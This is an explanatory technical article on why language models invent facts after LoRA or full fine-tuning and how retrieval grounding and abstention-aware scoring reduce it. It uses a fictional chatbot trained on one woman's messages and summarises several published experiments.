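# Confabulation in fine-tuned language models: why facts are invented after adapter training and how retrieval grounding reduces it

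## The basics of confabulation, adapters and retrieval

A language model confabulates when it fluently and confidently states as fact something it has no basis for. This often happens after fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller body of text, such as one person's messages, a company's documents or a list of new facts. Developers commonly fine-tune by training an adapter, a small set of new weights (the adjustable numbers inside a model) added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. One remedy is retrieval grounding, in which software fetches relevant passages from the person's or company's records and puts them in the prompt with the question.

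In this fictional example, a developer trains an adapter on four years of Ines Falk's text messages so that a chatbot can answer in her voice and about her life. The developer then asks it three questions. When asked who wrote *Middlemarch*, the chatbot answers Charlotte Brontë, although the base model, before this training, answered George Eliot every time. When asked where Ines moved in the spring of 2023, it answers Sheffield, but she wrote about Leeds in a dozen messages. Ines never mentioned a brother, yet when asked for his name, the chatbot replies that Daniel is two years older and lives in Bristol.

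The answer "Charlotte Brontë" is a *forgotten fact*, a wrong answer after fine-tuning to a question the base model answered correctly. "Sheffield" is a *misrecalled fact*, a wrong answer to a question whose answer was in the fine-tuning data. "Daniel" is an *invented fact*, an answer given when neither the model's earlier knowledge nor the fine-tuning data contains one. Researchers commonly call all three hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", which covers all three kinds.

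The errors covered by this single word need different fixes and different evidence. More training on the same messages might correct Sheffield to Leeds, but it cannot supply the name of a brother who appears in none of them. The developer needs a record of the model's answers before training to show that it forgot George Eliot, and somebody has to search four years of messages and find no mention of a brother to show that it invented Daniel.

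### Why a name comes out when no name is stored

A language model works by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

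Training adjusts the weights to make the texts in the training data more probable. According to OpenAI, those texts have no labels marking them as true or false, and the model receives only examples of fluent language.

Suppose a model has written "Her brother's name is". It has learned from millions of sentences that a first name comes next. First names together might have a 95% probability, with no single name above 4% (these figures are only illustrative). The software picks one, such as "Daniel", and the sentence reads as smoothly as if the name had been on record. "Daniel" is now part of the text the model must continue, so it soon invents an age and a city for him too. The printed answer doesn't show how evenly the probability was spread across names.

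Asking a model the same question several times can reveal confabulation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, a model of about 600 billion parameters, was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

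The same researchers derived a lower bound on such errors, which they set out again in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They turn the model into a judge. The judge sees statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

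error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid answers, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities for the accepted statements depart from their true share of the training distribution. A model that has never seen someone's birthday might give each date a probability of 1/365. With 364 wrong dates, the threshold is 1/364, which is higher than the probability of any date, so the judge rejects every statement in its test. Half of those statements are true, so its error rate is one half. With two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364 in 365, or 99.7%.

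A second result concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. Country capitals appear often in the data, and models rarely get them wrong.

The theorems assume that a model's probabilities match its training distribution reasonably well. An adapter trained for twenty passes over the same few messages may not meet that condition, so the bound can't be applied directly to Ines's case. The reasoning behind it still applies, because a sibling's name can't be inferred from any pattern in her messages. The theorems also don't imply that invention is unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it output "I don't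 know" to everything else.

### The word "confabulation"

*Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a review of psychological research, traces the term "confabulation" to Korsakoff's descriptions of patients with amnesia. In 1901 Bonhoeffer distinguished spontaneous, dream-like confabulation from a "confabulation of embarrassment", which fills a gap in memory. *Stranger than Fiction* illustrates this gap-filling with a patient known as Henry, who has damage to the frontal part of his brain. Henry correctly reports that he is married with four children, but says he has been married for four months when it has been thirty years. Asked how he came to have four children so quickly, he says that he adopted them. This explanation is false, but he is not lying, because he believes it.

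In psychiatry, "hallucination" means a sensory experience with no outside stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object to using the word for language models because they have no senses. They concede that "confabulation" is less familiar and less vivid. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, make the same point about perception and add that "confabulation" is more considerate of people with mental illness and suggests less malice. They also say the word fits healthy people, who routinely rebuild memories with some made-up detail.

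Sui and colleagues also argue that confabulation reflects a useful impulse to tell coherent stories, though one can use the term without accepting that argument. Using a classifier that scores how story-like a text is, from 0 to 1, they found that hallucinated responses scored higher on average than truthful ones in three collections of dialogue. The gap was clear in FaithDial (0.620 against 0.518), but people had written those responses. In HaluEval, where ChatGPT produced the hallucinated responses, the gap was smaller (0.655 against 0.638).

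The parallel with patients also has limits. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* compares only their outward behaviour, in that both patients and models fill gaps with something coherent, and treats the mechanisms as fundamentally different. Henry is filling gaps in a damaged memory of his own life, whereas a model generates text from probabilities over tokens.

Definitions of confabulation vary. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves the term for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Three different birthdays fit that definition, but a fine-tuned model that names Daniel on every attempt might not, even though it has no more basis for the name. Philosophers of memory dispute whether a confabulation has to be false. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* argues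 that the same process can happen to produce a true statement. If Ines does have a brother called Daniel, the model still made up its answer, and that matters more than whether the answer was correct when deciding whether to trust the next one.

### Fine-tuning and the LoRA adapter

Fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on new text. For Ines, the developer would typically turn each exchange into an example, with the incoming message as the prompt and her reply as the target, and adjust the weights only for errors on the reply. The model gets better at producing her replies, but the training data contains few examples in which the right response to a question about her life is that she never mentioned it, unless the developer adds them.

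Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so developers often use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Much of a model's computation consists of multiplying a list of numbers by a large weight matrix. LoRA leaves that matrix alone and adds a correction to it. In the form given by Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, with W₀ standing for the original matrix:

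W = W₀ + (a/r)BA

W₀ takes in d_in numbers and puts out d_out. A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns, where the rank r is small. The scale a is fixed. Training changes only A and B, which together hold r(d_in + d_out) weights.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, A and B contain 32,768 each, so the developer trains 65,536 weights, one for every 256 in the original matrix. W₀ transforms an input of 4,096 numbers exactly as it did before training. A reduces the same input to eight numbers, B expands those eight to 4,096, and the model adds the scaled result to the output of W₀. Training usually starts with B set to zero, so the adapted model initially produces the same outputs as the base model. A full adapter repeats this for many matrices, and its total capacity is limited. Tan and colleagues measured roughly 2 to 3.4 bits per trained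 weight.

Adapter training leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so removing the adapter restores the model's knowledge of George Eliot. The adapter can still disrupt that knowledge while it is active, because the correction BA applies to every input to the matrix, whether it comes from a question about Ines or one about Victorian novels. The exceptions are inputs that A maps close to zero, which receive almost no correction.

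In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev et al. (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, by asking it the same questions under several prompts before and after training it on new facts. Some facts that it had produced reliably before training became unreliable or disappeared.

### Retrieval grounding, step by step

An adapter has no entry for "brother" that a program could open and find empty. A written record is different, because software can search it. Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, uses a simple version of retrieval that shows the usual parts. Applied to Ines, it would run like this:

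1. Software splits her messages into passages of 256 tokens, somewhat under 200 English words each.
2. An embedding model, here one named BGE-large, converts every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. When a question arrives, the same model converts it into a vector q. The software compares q with each passage vector v by their cosine, q·v / (|q||v|), which is higher the more closely the two directions agree.
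4. The five passages with the highest cosines go into the prompt ahead of the question. An added instruction tells the model to reply that the subject has not come up if the passages are not relevant.
5. The model answers from the passages or abstains, that is, replies that the answer is not known or that nobody mentioned it.

The model's weights do not change at any point. A developer can use retrieval with the base model alone or together with an adapter.

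For the question about the move, the top passages will probably include one in which Ines complains about the stairs in her new flat in Leeds, and the model only has to copy the city. The question about the brother is harder because the software always supplies the five highest-ranked passages, even if none of them is relevant. One may be about a colleague's brother. This procedure has no cut-off below which the search returns nothing, so it is up to the model to abstain. The model still works by next-token prediction, but the text it continues now contains Ines's own words and an explicit instruction that makes "we have not discussed that" a likely continuation.

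### Counting inventions

The obvious score for checking whether retrieval helps is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, but accuracy doesn't distinguish wrong answers from questions the model did not attempt. *Introducing SimpleQA* explains that OpenAI's graders count the two separately on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's published SimpleQA figures for two of its own models, neither fine-tuned on anyone's messages, show why the distinction matters.

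| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy than the newer model, but it also gave a false answer nearly three times as often. Accuracy counts abstentions and false answers alike as questions the model failed to get right, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. For example, a guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues (2025) checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

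Separating wrong answers from abstentions is still not enough to test a model for Ines. Every SimpleQA question has an answer, and so will every question a developer writes by reading through her messages. Such a test can't show whether the model would invent a brother for her.

Deng therefore uses two kinds of questions. A presence question asks about something in the person's record, such as the city where they live, with "Berlin" as the right answer. An absence question asks about something the person never mentioned. Deng's example is whether they have ever mentioned a peanut allergy, and the right answer is no.

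A single score for presence and absence questions would hide which kind a model gets wrong. On a test with fifty of each, a model that has memorised everything Ines wrote but makes up an answer to everything else scores 50%. So does a model that replies "she never mentioned it" to every question. Scored separately, the first gets 100% on presence and 0% on absence, and the second gets the reverse. The two models need opposite repairs. Deng found, on fifty synthetic users, that real systems can also lean in opposite directions, though less completely.

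Clinicians do something similar with patients. The Confabulation Battery, a set of interview questions for people with memory disorders, includes separately scored questions to which the proper answer is "I don't know". In *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, Kopelman (2023) describes a 61-year-old patient who answered one of these questions by saying that Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur.

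The wording of an absence question affects how hard it is. "Has Ines ever mentioned a brother?" can naturally be answered "no", so a model that tends to answer "no" will pass without using her messages. "What is her brother's name?" presupposes a brother, so a fluent reply would give a name. A low rate of invention on the first form is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on the second, which is closer to how a user who assumes there is a brother would ask.

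## Two experiments that taught models facts they did not know

Almost all the facts about Ines Falk in her messages are new to the base model. An adapter trained on them has to learn that she moved to Leeds without changing what the model already knows, such as who wrote *Middlemarch*. Two experiments tested how well fine-tuning does this. In both, researchers sorted facts by whether the model already knew them, taught it some of the unknown ones, and then questioned it about the rest.

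Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the first experiment, reported in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, on PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of a Google model from 2023. They updated every weight instead of training an adapter. Models have changed a lot since then, so the exact figures are out of date, but researchers still use the study's way of sorting facts, and others have reproduced its main finding.

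### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

Gekhman and colleagues took their questions from EntityQuestions, a collection of short-answer questions made from entries in the Wikidata database ("Where is Paris located?", "France"). To test whether PaLM 2-S knew an answer, they asked each question in ten different prompts, each beginning with four randomly chosen solved questions of the same kind. From each prompt they collected one greedy answer, generated by always choosing the most probable token, and 16 sampled answers, generated by choosing tokens partly at random. This gave them 170 answers per question, and they used the number of correct ones to place the fact in one of four categories. They called this scheme SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge).

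| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not considered | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not considered | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
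| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

Testing each fact with only one prompt would have put many facts in the wrong row, because the model's answers could change with the prompt. For example, it gave the capital of Toledo District as Belmopan under one prompt and Punta Gorda under another.

The scoring required an exact match, so some facts could have been labeled Unknown only because the model worded the answer differently. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 rejected answers and found that 90 were wrong. The other ten were paraphrases, or were more or less specific than the reference answer. No fine-tuned version of the model got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right, which also supports the label.

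### Learned slowly, harmful once learned

Every training set in the main experiment had 6,142 questions and answers, and the sets differed only in their share of unknown facts, which ranged from none to all. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so training neither repeated nor contradicted the tested facts. To answer correctly, the model had to rely on what it knew before fine-tuning.

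The researchers examined each model at two points in training. The first, called early stopping, was when the model scored best on a separate set of development questions. This happened after 5 to 10 epochs, or passes through the training data. The second was after 50 epochs, when the model reproduced every training answer.

When the training set was half known and half unknown facts, the model had learned most of the known facts but only a few of the unknown ones by the early-stopping point. After that, accuracy on the development questions fell as the model learned the remaining unknown facts.

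Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the unknown facts caused that fall by doing harm or only by taking the place of more useful known facts in a training set of fixed size. They deleted the unknown facts and trained on the smaller set that was left. At early stopping, the deletion made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the models that had kept the unknown facts did clearly worse, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts. So the unknown facts had little effect until the model learned them, after which they made its performance worse.

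A regression over all the runs and epochs puts numbers on this:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known facts the model has learned so far, divided by the size of the whole training set, and U is the same for unknown facts. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86). For the half-and-half set, a model that has learned only the known half has a K of 0.5 and a U of 0, so the formula gives 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%. Once the model has also learned the unknown half, the formula subtracts 4.15 and gives 36.4%. The measured accuracies for this set were 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs. Both are more than two points above the formula's values, but the measured drop of 4.2 points is close to the predicted 4.15.

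A regression alone can't show cause, because K, U and training time all rise together. The deletion test is the better evidence for that.

The harm also extended to kinds of question missing from the training set. Gekhman and colleagues held back seven relations, including who founded a company and who wrote a book. Accuracy on these fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the kinds of question used in training. Learning where an obscure town is can therefore make a model slightly worse at naming a company founder it already knew.

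The largest losses came from training on unknown facts alone. That model answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at early stopping, but only 55.8% after 50 epochs. A model trained for just as long on MaybeKnown facts fell only from 98.4% to 97.5%, so long training alone does not explain the drop. Gekhman and colleagues did not test whether the lost answers were gone from the weights or the model merely failed to produce them.

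Later work found similar effects. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that performance on known facts fell by about 15 points, but not when the training data excluded unknown facts. It attributes the drop to interference between new and old facts. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, tested five Llama models and found that training on 1,920 examples led to performance up to 14% worse than training on 240. Results also varied by more than 12% depending on how well the model already knew the training facts.

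### What early stopping costs

Early stopping is an easy remedy if the developer only wants the chatbot to adopt a tone or a format, since nothing is lost by stopping before it learns the unknown facts. It defeats the purpose of a chatbot meant to answer questions about Ines's life, because a model stopped early retains the facts about George Eliot but has mostly not learned about Leeds. Filtering out unknown facts has the same drawback, since it would remove nearly everything she wrote about herself.

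Gekhman and colleagues also tried a third treatment, in which they kept the unknown questions in the half-and-half set but replaced their answers with "I don't know". They report the share of test questions the model answered and its accuracy on those, which give the following breakdown.

| Answers given for the unknown half | Stopped | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answers | Early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
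| The true answers | After 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | After 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Wrong answers fell by more than half, and long training no longer added any. Correct answers also fell, by four to seven points. This method suits questions the developer wants the chatbot to decline, such as what Ines's brother is called, but it can't teach the chatbot where she moved.

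### Ten facts in an adapter

Unlike the first experiment, the second set out to teach new facts, and it used LoRA. Pletenev and colleagues wrote 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and sorted them with a simpler version of SliCK. Across ten prompts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct always answered 2,732 of the questions correctly, answered 3,931 correctly only some of the time, and never answered the other 14,373 correctly. The researchers then trained adapters on between 1 and 3,000 of the unknown facts for ten epochs. The adapters had rank 1, the smallest possible.

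Afterwards they asked the model all 21,036 questions again and counted how many facts had moved up a category (from never to sometimes correct, for example) and how many had moved down. They also ran the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which uses questions that many people get wrong and asks the model to pick the one true answer from four or five.

| New facts taught | Learned | Moved up | Moved down | TruthfulQA |
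|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 38.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 3.4% | 5.3% | 35.9% |
| 10 | 100% | 2.1% | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| 50 | 100% | 6.0% | 14.8% | 30.6% |
| 100 | 98% | 6.7% | 17.2% | 30.4% |
| 500 | 100% | 9.6% | 19.5% | 29.0% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 22.2% | 23.5% | 29.4% |

The adapter learned nearly all the facts it was taught, even when there were 3,000. In every row, though, more facts moved down than up, and some of those that moved up were taught facts, which were among the questions. Most of the TruthfulQA decline had already happened at ten taught facts, which was also where the most facts moved down.

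After training, the model never gave the correct answer for some facts it had always answered correctly before. Teaching it one fact caused 5 such losses, teaching it ten caused 409 (15% of the facts it had reliably answered correctly), and teaching it a hundred caused 314. Some of these may not be real errors. The base model gave Amir Mokri's birthplace as Iran and the trained model gave it as Tehran, which the scoring counted as a loss although it may only be more specific. But the trained model was plainly wrong when it moved the Swiss village of Gachnang from the canton of Thurgau to Aargau.

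Training the adapter on ten facts also made the model repeat some answers far more often. Across all the questions and prompts, the base model gave 48,136 different answers, and the most common, "Animalia", appeared 661 times. After training on ten facts, the model gave only 22,804 different answers, and "Alençon", a town in Normandy, appeared 9,393 times. These overused answers accounted for 29% of the 409 losses. After training on a hundred facts, the variety of answers was back to normal, and overused answers accounted for only 5% of the losses. About half of the losses in that case fell within the broad types of subject or answer that the training had covered, such as populated places.

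The most telling change for confabulation was in refusals. The base model declined 3,189 questions, about 15% of the total, with phrases such as "I couldn't find any information". After training on a single fact it declined 758, and after ten facts it declined none. The ten-fact model answered only about 23 of the questions the base model had declined correctly under every prompt, so nearly all the others must have received wrong or unreliable answers. The training data contained no instruction to stop declining, but every example was a question followed by an answer.

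### Paraphrases or familiar facts

Pletenev and colleagues tried to reduce the damage in two ways. They added reworded versions of each new question, which a larger Llama model wrote, or mixed in facts that the model already answered reliably. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam on which the base model scored 67.7%. The results at 3,000 new facts were as follows.

| Added for each new fact | Learned | Moved up | Moved down | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
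|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 22.2% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 57.9% |
| 1 paraphrase | 97% | 22.2% | 23.0% | 31.9% | 60.5% |
| 10 paraphrases | 99% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 30.5% | 44.1% |
| 1 known fact | 92% | 22.9% | 20.2% | 25.7% | 62.3% |
| 10 known facts | 48% | 16.3% | 14.9% | 26.3% | 55.4% |

Paraphrases helped the adapter learn and somewhat improved its TruthfulQA score, but they hardly protected old facts at this size, and using ten paraphrases per fact seriously lowered its MMLU score. Adding known facts protected old knowledge better. With one known fact for each new one, the adapter learned 92% of the new facts, with more moves up than down. This is the best of these mixtures for a developer in Ines's case, though its TruthfulQA score was the worst in the table.

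In the last row, training with ten known facts for each new one brought the fewest losses, but the adapter had learned only 48% of the new facts when training ended. Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown facts harm a model once it has learned them, so losses may have been low partly because the adapter had learned less.

The ranking changes when there are fewer new facts. With ten new facts, adding one paraphrase per fact cut the downward moves from 24.5% to 15.4%, while adding a single known fact cut them only to 18.1%. Neither addition restored the refusals. The adapters trained with known facts almost never declined to answer, except when there was one new fact and at most one known fact.

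### Did the settings cause the damage?

A rank of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001 are both unusual choices, and a better-tuned adapter might have done less harm. (The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights.)

The adapter's rank did not stop it from learning, since it reproduced 98% of 3,000 facts. This fits with *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines. *LoRA Without Regret* compared ranks from 1 to 512 and found that low-rank adapters learned as quickly as higher-rank ones until they ran out of capacity.

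The learning rate Pletenev and colleagues used, 0.001, is harder to judge. It was a hundred times the rate Gekhman and colleagues used for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and lower at rank 1 than at higher ranks, so 0.001 looks high. However, the size of the first updates also depends on the fixed scale a in the LoRA formula. Pletenev and colleagues set a to 2, while Thinking Machines set it to 32, and the smaller scale offsets much of the difference.

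The number of updates is a better clue. Training used batches of 16 examples, so ten facts fit into one batch and ten epochs amount to about ten weight updates. After those updates, the adapter was already answering "Alençon" thousands of times. This looks like the effect of a few large steps on very narrow data, and smaller steps or an earlier stop might have avoided it. Pletenev and colleagues mention trying other ranks and learning rates but report results only for this combination, and they left early stopping for later work. In a check on a second model, Mistral-7B, quality again fell sharply between one and ten facts and recovered a little at a hundred.

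Still, forgetting also occurs at ranks above 1. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained rank-64 adapters at a learning rate of 0.0003, using only MaybeKnown facts, which should be the safest kind. Of the 34,426 facts that Qwen2-7B had known best, 3,192 (9%) ended up with no correct greedy answer. Llama-3-8B lost 381 of 34,739 (1%). When the researchers retested a model without any training, none of its best-known facts fell that far, so these losses are real forgetting. In that retest, about 9% did slip from HighlyKnown to MaybeKnown by chance, so small downward moves like those Pletenev and colleagues counted may include a good deal of noise. Qwen2 lost far more than Llama-3 under the same recipe, which suggests that the choice of base model matters.

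### When every fact of one kind is new

Gekhman and colleagues avoided made-up people, reasoning that a model usually has some knowledge of the subject and lacks only a particular fact about it. Ines is an exception, because the model has no knowledge of her. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, came closer to her case by inventing 3,000 people, each with a year of birth, a year of death, a university and a degree subject.

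They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short biographies of 2,000 of these people, making them known; the other 1,000 stayed unknown. They used questions about half of the known people for training and questions about the other half for testing. The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights for three epochs. The comparison model was trained only on questions about known people. For four other models, every training question about one attribute, such as the year of birth, concerned an unknown person.

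Accuracy on the affected attribute roughly halved each time. For years of birth, it fell from 54.9% to 25.2%, even though the model had been trained on biographies of the people in the test. Accuracy on the other attributes fell by about three percentage points at most. On a separate set of real questions from Wikidata, accuracy fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%.

When Dang and colleagues replaced only some of the known people for an attribute with unknown ones, accuracy declined gradually until the unknown people dominated. When they removed the remaining known people, leaving only unknown ones, accuracy dropped sharply even if there were few questions about that attribute. The mix of known and unknown people within each kind of fact therefore mattered more than the overall share of new facts. A training set drawn from Ines's messages is close to the second case, because all of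 its facts about where somebody lives or who their relatives are concern someone unknown to the model.

Part of this drop may occur because deleting the known people also removes training in recalling that attribute for known people. A run with no questions about years of birth would separate the effect of this missing training from harm done by the new facts.

The same doubt applies to the timing. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the affected attribute was already 52% below that of the comparison model after one epoch, and it was 49% below after 20. Early stopping would have prevented very little of this loss, whereas it prevented nearly all the harm in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. But Gekhman and colleagues compared their models with ones trained without the unknown facts, while Dang and colleagues compared theirs with one trained on known facts instead, which is a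 harder standard to meet.

Larger models were no less affected, with a relative fall of 81% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 74% for a 32-billion-parameter one, though both were trained for only one epoch at a lower learning rate. With real facts from EntityQuestions, the fall in the 1.5-billion-parameter model was smaller, at 37%.

Dang and colleagues also built twelve tasks that need a step of reasoning, such as working out the tenth anniversary of somebody's death. Training a model on one task with unknown people mostly hurt that task. Accuracy on the anniversary task fell from 67.7% to 9.1%, while accuracy on the other eleven barely changed. The researchers report that the harm spread more to plain factual questions than to other reasoning tasks. This finding is less certain, because much of the average harm comes from questions about degree subjects, where accuracy ranged from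 15.7% to 35.5% across the twelve models, against a baseline of 29.7%. One of the lowest scores on those questions came from a model whose new facts were all about years of birth.

Training on unknown facts reduced performance more on tasks with similar wording than on tasks with similar meaning. Performance fell by 25.6% on the reasoning task itself, by 18.8% on a version with nearly the same wording and the same meaning, and by 16.6% on one with similar wording but a different meaning. It fell by only 6.7% on a version with the same meaning but different wording. A developer who checks for forgotten facts with reworded questions could therefore miss much of the loss.

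As accuracy fell, the model also gave less weight to the person's name when it produced an answer. Dang and colleagues found that training on known facts had the opposite effect, so they tried to repair a model trained only on unknown facts by finishing its training with known facts, amounting to 20% of the data. Accuracy on known people came close to that of the comparison model. Mixing the same known facts in throughout training helped less. The final step helped even with an attribute that its training facts left out, so it did more than refresh particular facts. A developer would still have to check that the model retains the new facts after this step.

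### A company's question set

The experiments so far used short factual questions from databases. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) ran a small test with 1,260 questions and answers about the software library of a company called Lamini, which is closer to the material a business would use. They trained a rank-64 adapter for four epochs on Llama-2-7B-chat, which is now an old model.

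GPT-4 graded 44% of the test answers as correct, 38% as correct with added details, and 18% as wrong. These results are less impressive because the test questions closely resembled the training questions. The answers also averaged 86 words, compared with 48 for the reference answers, which leaves more room for unchecked claims.

The researchers then tested 39 function and parameter names that were probably new to the model. They judged that a reader could guess the purpose of 23 of them, such as *cancel_job*, from the name alone, and that the other 16, such as *test_cache*, were harder to guess. Each name had to pass one stage to reach the next.

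| Stage | Guessable names (23) | Other names (16) |
|---|---|---|
| Describes what the function does | 20 | 3 |
| Names the function when given its purpose | 9 | 0 |
| Picks it out from similar invented names | 1 | 0 |

The gap in the first row suggests that the model was mostly inferring the purpose from the name. The 0 in the second row is based on only three names, because the other 13 had already dropped out. The test also has no pre-training score for the model, so it doesn't show how much the adapter added.

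These failures are errors of recall, since the names were in the training data. The model also invented at least one product capability. When the researchers asked whether Lamini could work with audio and video, the model replied that Lamini's engine could be trained on both. According to the reference answer, which GPT-4 put together from two entries in the data, the product is not designed to process video.

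Porwal and colleagues' adapter may not have been trained enough. Its learning rate was a twentieth of the one Pletenev and colleagues used, and it made four passes through the data instead of ten. The tests also differed. Pletenev and colleagues asked the same questions they had trained on, while Porwal and colleagues reversed the question, giving the purpose and asking for the name. An adapter that scores 98% on the first kind of test could still fail the second.

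## Why fine-tuned models answer questions about people they know nothing of

Most of the errors in those experiments involved facts that the model had learned before fine-tuning or that appeared in the fine-tuning data. When Ines Falk's chatbot invents a brother, the model had no fact about a brother for fine-tuning to damage. The chatbot only had to reply that she never mentioned one. Models can give such replies before fine-tuning, but Pletenev and colleagues' adapter no longer declined any questions after learning ten facts.

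### The imitation argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, offered an explanation in a 2023 talk on which The Decoder reported. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, set out the reasoning at more length. It runs as follows:

1. Pretraining leaves a model with a large store of facts. Fine-tuning on questions and answers is meant to teach it how to use that store.
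2. One training example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". The model already has this fact, so the example trains it to find a stored answer and state it.
3. Another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the model has never come across the answer, "Solo". Training raises the probability of "Solo" anyway, although nothing in the store leads to it.
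4. The model may simply memorise that pair, which does no harm. If it generalises from the example, however, it learns to produce an answer of the right form when it has nothing to draw on.
5. The people who write the examples can't see what the model knows, so they can't leave out questions like the one about Han Solo.

Goldberg had a general-purpose assistant in mind, for which memorising individual pairs is of little use. Ines's chatbot does need to memorise them, because the developer wants it to learn "Leeds". But every example about her life is like the Han Solo question, because it shows the model a personal detail that it had no way of knowing.

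If the argument is right, a model's inventions should depend on the answers paired with unfamiliar questions in its training data. Changing those answers to "I don't know" should make the model abstain on other unfamiliar questions, but giving the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen questions should not. Schulman also predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would invent more, because those answers draw on facts the small model lacks. Goldberg added that such a model may also copy ChatGPT's refusals and so decline questions it could have answered.

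Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. The first was that fine-tuning can add "Solo" to the model's stored knowledge if it changes all the weights or trains an adapter. The example would then teach a fact without teaching the model to invent answers. The second was that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, models trained on human-written answers made things up less often than models given further training by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training favours those that score well. Another reader replied that the difference was small and appeared only in the largest model.

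### Blind guesses

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned the argument into a precise hypothesis and tested it with LoRA adapters of rank 16 on Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. They reasoned that a model which can't work out the answers to its unfamiliar training questions can still reduce its training loss, the penalty that training tries to lower. It can learn the single best guess to make on all of them:

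P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples

Here sᵢ is the target answer for example i and L is the loss. P is the same for every question, so Kang and colleagues call it a "blind guess". In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the target, and the best blind guess matches how often each answer occurs. If half the unfamiliar questions have the answer B and half have C, guessing each with probability ½ gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, per question. Spreading the guess evenly over A, B, C and D gives a loss of ln 4, or 1.39. Training therefore pushes the model to learn the split between B and C, even if it learns nothing about any of the questions.

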